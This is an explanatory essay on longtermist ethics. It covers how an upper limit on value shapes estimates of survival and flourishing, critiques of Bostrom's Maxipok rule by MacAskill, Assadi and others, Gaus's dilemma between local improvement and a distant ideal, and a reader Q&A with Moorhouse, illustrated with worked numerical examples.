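A higher ceiling can also lower S, because it widens the near-zero band, which extends to 0.1% of the ceiling. For example, a future worth 0.5% of the ceiling counts as survival, but if the ceiling rises tenfold, the same future is worth 0.05% of it and counts as an existential catastrophe.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of extinction, a 30% chance of a permanent, dreary regime worth 5, and a 50% chance of a future worth 157, and events this century will settle which happens. With a ceiling of 1,000, the regime counts as survival, so S is 80%, F is 10% and the ratio is 36. With a ceiling of 10,000, the regime counts as a catastrophe, so S falls to 50%, F falls to 1.57% and the ratio rises to about 63. If S had stayed at 80%, F would have fallen to 1% and the ratio would have risen to 396. Reclassifying the regime therefore removes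 most of the apparent increase.

A campaign that made the regime one percentage point less likely, and the future worth 157 one percentage point more likely, would add 1.52 units under either ceiling. It would count as work on flourishing under the lower ceiling and as work on survival under the higher one, so a charity that funds only the prevention of existential catastrophes would consider it only under the higher ceiling.

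### Maxipok and the clustering of futures

Under Bostrom's Maxipok rule, people trying to do impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against this rule in *Beyond Existential Risk*. In their main example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons create a 1% chance of extinction. A strong world government could remove the danger, but would permanently make the future 5% less valuable by reducing diversity and increasing authoritarian control.

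They split the value that an action adds into two parts:

**added value = (P′ − P)K + P′(K′ − K)**

*P* is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and *K* is the expected value if the world avoids it. *P*′ and *K*′ are the same quantities after the action. If *K* is 100, the world government gains (1 − 0.99) × 100 = 1 by reducing risk, but lowering the value of survival changes the total by 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The net effect is −4, so following Maxipok leads to the worse option. The government would be worthwhile only if the risk of extinction were above 5%, and calculating this doesn't require an upper limit on value.

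MacAskill and Assadi think Maxipok would be a good rule if a claim they call Dichotomy were true: futures cluster strongly near worthlessness or near some high value, and no action could move them out of those clusters. One argument for Dichotomy is that any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would eventually achieve 90%, just as objects that come close enough to a planet fall into its orbit. They reply that an immortal dictator could steer society towards almost any result, and might refuse to hear moral arguments that could change his mind.

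Dichotomy might also follow from a bounded view of value. The maximum would have to be low enough for most surviving civilisations to approach it, but well above what the world has already achieved. MacAskill and Assadi's main objection concerns suffering. They imagine a solar system that will become full of beings in agony, and a technology that will either end civilisation painlessly beforehand or make the hell ten times as large. If ten times as many victims are ten times as bad, the technology is worth using only if the chance of the painless end is above 90%. (The paper gives the condition as a chance below 10%, which fits the chance of the larger hell.)

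Badness may keep growing with size even if goodness doesn't. About 10²² star systems are within reach, so if a common-sense utopia is close to the maximum good, the worst futures could be more than 10²² times as bad as the best are good. Even a tiny chance of such futures would then make the expected value of survival negative and Maxipok terrible advice. This objection is strong against views that limit only goodness. It doesn't apply if badness is limited too, though MacAskill and Assadi find such a limit very implausible.

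Another argument for Dichotomy is that one use of resources, which they call "valorium", might be vastly better than the rest. A civilisation would then achieve a great deal by making valorium and comparatively little by making anything else. They test whether the best uses produce more than 1,000 times as much value as ordinary good ones. People they polled informally would generally refuse to take an even chance of death for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences, which counts somewhat against such extreme differences. But people may refuse simply because they don't want to die or can't imagine such experiences.

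Even if valorium exists, groups with different values might divide the stars. If people who want valorium control 30% of the resources, the future achieves about 30% of the ceiling, and raising their share to 31% adds value without preventing a catastrophe. With many groups, the possible outcomes could cluster again. If 10,000 groups each had an independent 10% chance of using equal shares well, the total would almost certainly be between 9% and 11% of the ceiling. Raising each group's chance to 11% would make that cluster a tenth more valuable, but Dichotomy assumes that no action can do this.

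MacAskill and Assadi add that someone unsure whether futures cluster should average the possibilities, and the average of a clustered and a spread-out distribution is spread out. The average could still cluster if the best futures were much better on the theories that imply clustering, which depends on how one compares value between theories. No theory dominates the average if all are given the same ceiling, but the theory with the most extreme best outcomes dominates if an ordinary event, such as stubbing a toe, is given the same value on every theory. In that case, someone who takes seriously a theory on which the best uses are 1,000 times better than others must also consider theories on which they are 100,000 or ten billion times better, and the average may have no limit.

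Maxipok could still hold without Dichotomy if all lesser changes faded over time. MacAskill and Assadi reply that permanent lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. They also point out that if only extinction had lasting effects, the right rule would be narrower than Maxipok. It would not favour preventing an AI takeover, because AI systems that replaced humans would continue a civilisation that humans started.

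Forethought's *Against Maxipok* proposes replacing Maxipok with a focus on "grand challenges", which it describes as events where people's decisions could change the expected value of life from Earth by at least 0.1%. This threshold is a share of expected value, so it doesn't change with the upper limit, unlike the cut-off for survival, which is 0.1% of that limit.

### The weaker claim about clustering

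Bostrom called Maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb. Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, objects that a rule of thumb can't be false and should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules. He thinks MacAskill and Assadi chose an unusually strong version of Maxipok, which needs an implausibly strong version of Dichotomy to support it. Before abandoning the rule, he would want both proof that better actions exist and practical guidance for finding them.

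He finds it more plausible to make the weaker claim that most lock-ins with predictable, harmful long-term effects would leave a world less than 10% as good as one without them, and so would count as existential catastrophes anyway. He allows for exceptions, such as a universe split evenly between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't. He compares the world with the lock-in to the world without it, so doubling the upper limit wouldn't affect the comparison. His 10% threshold closely matches the 90% loss of expected value that Greaves suggests as a threshold for catastrophe.

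The weaker claim can support Maxipok as a rule of thumb even if "most" is wrong. Suppose mild lock-ins, which remove 5% of the future's value, are ten times as likely as drastic ones, which remove 95%. For every 95 units of value lost to drastic lock-ins, mild ones would remove 50. Drastic lock-ins would therefore cause about two thirds of the damage, despite being only one in eleven of the total. Without any other information, it would be sensible to start with them. The remaining third would still justify work on milder lock-ins that were easy to prevent, and the rule would still lead to the wrong choice about the world government.

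An earlier post, *Beyond Maxipok*, treats avoiding existential risk as necessary but not sufficient for a good long-term outcome. It proposes also helping the world begin a good process of reflection, without yet committing to a particular version. This keeps Maxipok's emphasis on safety while giving people something to work towards after survival.

### How the ceiling affects the clusters

Changing the upper limit leaves the relative distances between futures the same but changes which ones count as "near worthless" or "near best", as the five futures in the first example show.

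| Future | Probability | Share of physical optimum | Share of star-faring civilisation | Share of common-sense utopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Patched-up present | 50% | 0.01% | 1% | 20% |
| Common-sense utopia | 29% | 0.05% | 5% | 100% |
| Star-faring civilisation | 1% | 1% | 100% | 2,000% |
| Physical optimum | one in a billion | 100% | 10,000% | 200,000% |

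If the ceiling is the physical optimum, 99% of the probability lies within 0.1% of zero, so almost every future looks worthless. If it is the star-faring civilisation, most futures look poor and a few look excellent. If it is the common-sense utopia, half the probability is at 20% of the ceiling, far from both zero and 100%.

What one should do under Maxipok therefore depends on the ceiling, even though the expected value of each action doesn't. Suppose an action would remove the common-sense utopia's 29% chance, with 0.1 percentage points going to the star-faring civilisation, raising its chance from 1% to 1.1%, and the other 28.9 going to extinction. The expected value would fall from 29.5 to 16. If the ceiling is the physical optimum and the cut-off is 0.1%, the utopia already counts as a catastrophe, so the action raises the chance of an OK outcome and should be taken under Maxipok. With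 either lower ceiling, the utopia counts as OK, so the action cuts the chance of an OK outcome from 80% to 51.1% and should not be taken.

Few people who follow Maxipok would accept the first verdict, which suggests they have in mind a much lower ceiling than physics alone allows. The example also shows that Maxipok requires both two visible clusters and futures within each cluster that are close in value compared with the gap between clusters. Here, the utopia is worth 50 and extinction is worth nothing.

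### When the nearest improvement leads away from the ideal

People who agree on the upper limit may still disagree about whether to aim for it. In the April 2026 question session that Tremlett announced, a reader compared society to a ship on a sea with better and worse regions. The reader accepted that the best futures are a narrow target, but noted that Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves expect humanity to miss it. He asked why people shouldn't improve the ship and move towards better waters nearby instead of steering for a distant island.

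The philosopher Gerald Gaus describes a related problem in *The Tyranny of the Ideal*. *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus’ The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017) quotes him on what he calls "The Choice", between "relatively certain (perhaps large) local improvements in justice" and the pursuit of a much less certain ideal. Local improvements can lead away from the ideal, just as a walker who always goes uphill can climb a nearby hill and move away from a distant mountain. Gaus also doubts that societies can identify the ideal, because people who think alike can imagine few alternatives, while a diverse society may see more but disagree about what to look for.

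Suppose society is now worth 30, and a reliable reform would make it worth 45 permanently. Society could instead pursue an ideal worth 100, but a failed attempt would leave it stuck at 10. Pursuing the ideal has the higher expected value only if its chance of success is above 39%. If the ideal were worth 200, a chance above 18% would be enough. But if the ideal is still worth 100 and the upper limit rises to 1,000 only because it now includes another society that nobody can reach, the required chance is still 39%.

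Moorhouse distinguished two worries in his answer. One is that maximising the chance of a great future could lower expected value, for example by concentrating power and hoping that whoever holds it chooses well. He found this fairly plausible, but said nobody thinks people should always maximise that chance. He treats making great futures more likely as a rule of thumb for increasing expected value, like Maxipok, so it should be set aside when following it would lower expected value.

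The other worry is that maximising expected value might mean taking a long shot at a great future and getting a mediocre or bad one if it fails. Moorhouse was sympathetic to this too, and said that a person can believe a plan has the highest expected value and still think it is the wrong plan. He hopes that, in practice, aiming for great futures and improving ordinary ones will require similar actions, such as opposing concentrated power. The reader recommended Gaus's account of The Choice, where the two aims require opposite actions.

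MacAskill's comments in the discussion of Forethought's announcement cast some doubt on the example of concentrated power. He said he strongly shares the usual preference for liberalism and decentralisation, but feels torn. If value grows in proportion to resources, a real chance of a near-best future can be better than a guaranteed decent one, which weakens a common argument against autocracy outside the solar system. The case for a single decision-maker is stronger if a great future has to get many things right at once. If there are five requirements, each with an even chance of being met, independent decisions would meet all five about 3% of the time, while a single ruler who got either everything right or everything wrong would meet them all 50% of the time. Someone with a bounded view, for whom a decent future has most of the possible value, would have much less reason to take that gamble.
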